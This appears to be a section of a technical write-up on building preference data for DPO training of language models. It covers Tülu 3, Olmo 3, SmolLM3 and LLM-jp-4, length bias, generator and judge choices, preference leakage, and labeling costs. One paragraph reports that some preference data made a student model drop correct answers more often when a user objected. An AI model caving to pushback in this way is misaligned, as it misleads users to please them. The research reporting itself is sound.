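In both main sources, the chosen answers tended to be longer. The chosen answer was more than 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered math scores after DPO, but the model that gave shorter answers performed better after the reinforcement learning that followed. Geng and Lambert add that length bias had made some versions score better on hallucination tests but seem to hallucinate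 more in use.

With the Qwen3 pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the 2024 AIME were still rising at that point. The Tülu 3 developers, by contrast, had seen steady gains from adding prompts. The repetitive style of responses from a fixed pair of models could explain the difference, but early experiments with judged data for Olmo 3 showed similar peaks. The Olmo 3 developers therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

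The choice of generators also affected behavior that these benchmarks don't measure. Blank and colleagues retrained the Olmo 3 student with other fixed pairs of generators and tested how often it dropped a correct answer when a user objected. When OLMo 2 32B wrote the chosen answers and OLMo 2 7B the rejected ones, the rate was 11.9%, about the same as after SFT. With the original Qwen3 generators, it was more than three times as high. The rate also rose with the number of preference pairs, from 27% after 50,000 Qwen3 pairs to 33% after 100,000.

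### Fixed pairs for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before the final answer, and few models' reasoning is available as training data. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, can answer with or without such reasoning. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the team used the Tülu 3 preference data for ordinary answers. The team had no comparable dataset for reasoning, so it generated one with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

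The team trained SmolLM3 with Anchored Preference Optimization, which did better than DPO in the team's internal tests. The team reported no comparison of generators. Qwen3 32B had also written some of the reasoning in SmolLM3's SFT data, so the chosen answers were probably closer to SmolLM3's own writing than an unfamiliar model's answers would have been.

Ai2 used the same two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, for Olmo 3 Think and gave the shortage of open reasoning models as the reason for not building a judged pool. It did test whether the rejected answers were needed. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 70.3 on ten tests after SFT. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, and every test score fell. Using DPO instead, with the same answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

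This resembles Geng and colleagues' result, except that their generators were mostly no better than the student. Qwen3 32B was far better than the student, averaging 83.2 on these tests. The developers suspect that SFT hurt because the student had already trained on better reasoning than Qwen3 32B's.

DPO raised the student's score on the 2025 AIME from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered its IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2. The developers made up this loss by adding reinforcement learning with rewards that mostly came from automatic checks. In a single run for each option, the student that had first gone through DPO averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for the one that had skipped it, and their IFEval scores were within half a point of each other.

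The developers tested some parts of this recipe less. They selected the mixture of prompts in experiments without reasoning, because long reasoning traces made each experiment much more expensive. They removed chosen answers with excessive repetition or mentions of other AI developers, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because they thought a flawed one could provide a useful contrast. This also lets the student easily recognize rejected answers by such flaws.

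### Answers from the student alone

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) instead used only the two student models they were training to generate answers for their preference data. The students, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each wrote four answers per prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored them. The students received separate datasets of 154,561 and 144,131 pairs. When several answers tied for the lowest score, up to two of them could become rejected answers to the same chosen one.

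The judge scored answers to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The developers kept a safety pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and the worst scored at least 1 point lower. Relative to the length of the scale, this rule is about as strict as their rule for helpfulness data. Safety pairs made up less than 1% of the data.

These filters removed more pairs when the student reasoned for longer. From one set of Japanese math problems, the smaller student's data has 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high, probably because with more reasoning all four answers were more often correct, which left no gap. A student that improves therefore supplies fewer usable pairs from the same prompts, while a pool with weak outside models would still supply bad answers.

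The project doesn't use data from OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude or Llama, because their license terms could restrict how it releases its own models. That rules out Tülu 3's judge and part of its pool. But the project had used Qwen3 32B for another task, so it could still have used a pool of openly licensed models or the fixed Qwen3 pair.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written both the reasoning and the final answers for most of the student's SFT data. If it favors text like its own, as in preference leakage, it would reward the student for sounding like it. Liu and colleagues don't report a test of another judge, pool or pairing rule. Their evaluation compares the finished models with other developers' models, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed. They also took most prompts from the SFT data, although new prompts had done slightly better in the Tülu 3 test.

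### What the labels cost

Geng and colleagues put the cost of Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels at $10,000, which works out to 3.7 cents per prompt, or just under a cent for each of four answers. Training cost less. DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost about $200 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, or about $3,000 at the same price. Developers can reuse the labels in any number of training runs, so the labeling cost per run falls as they run more experiments.

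An open-weight judge can cost much less, and the Tülu 3 test of five judges suggests that its labels can work almost as well. Melikidze and colleagues spent 600 GPU-hours scoring 1.8 million answers, which comes to $1,500 at the same assumed price, or less than a tenth of a cent per answer. Generating the answers cost another $1,500, so a large pool is still expensive even with a cheap judge.
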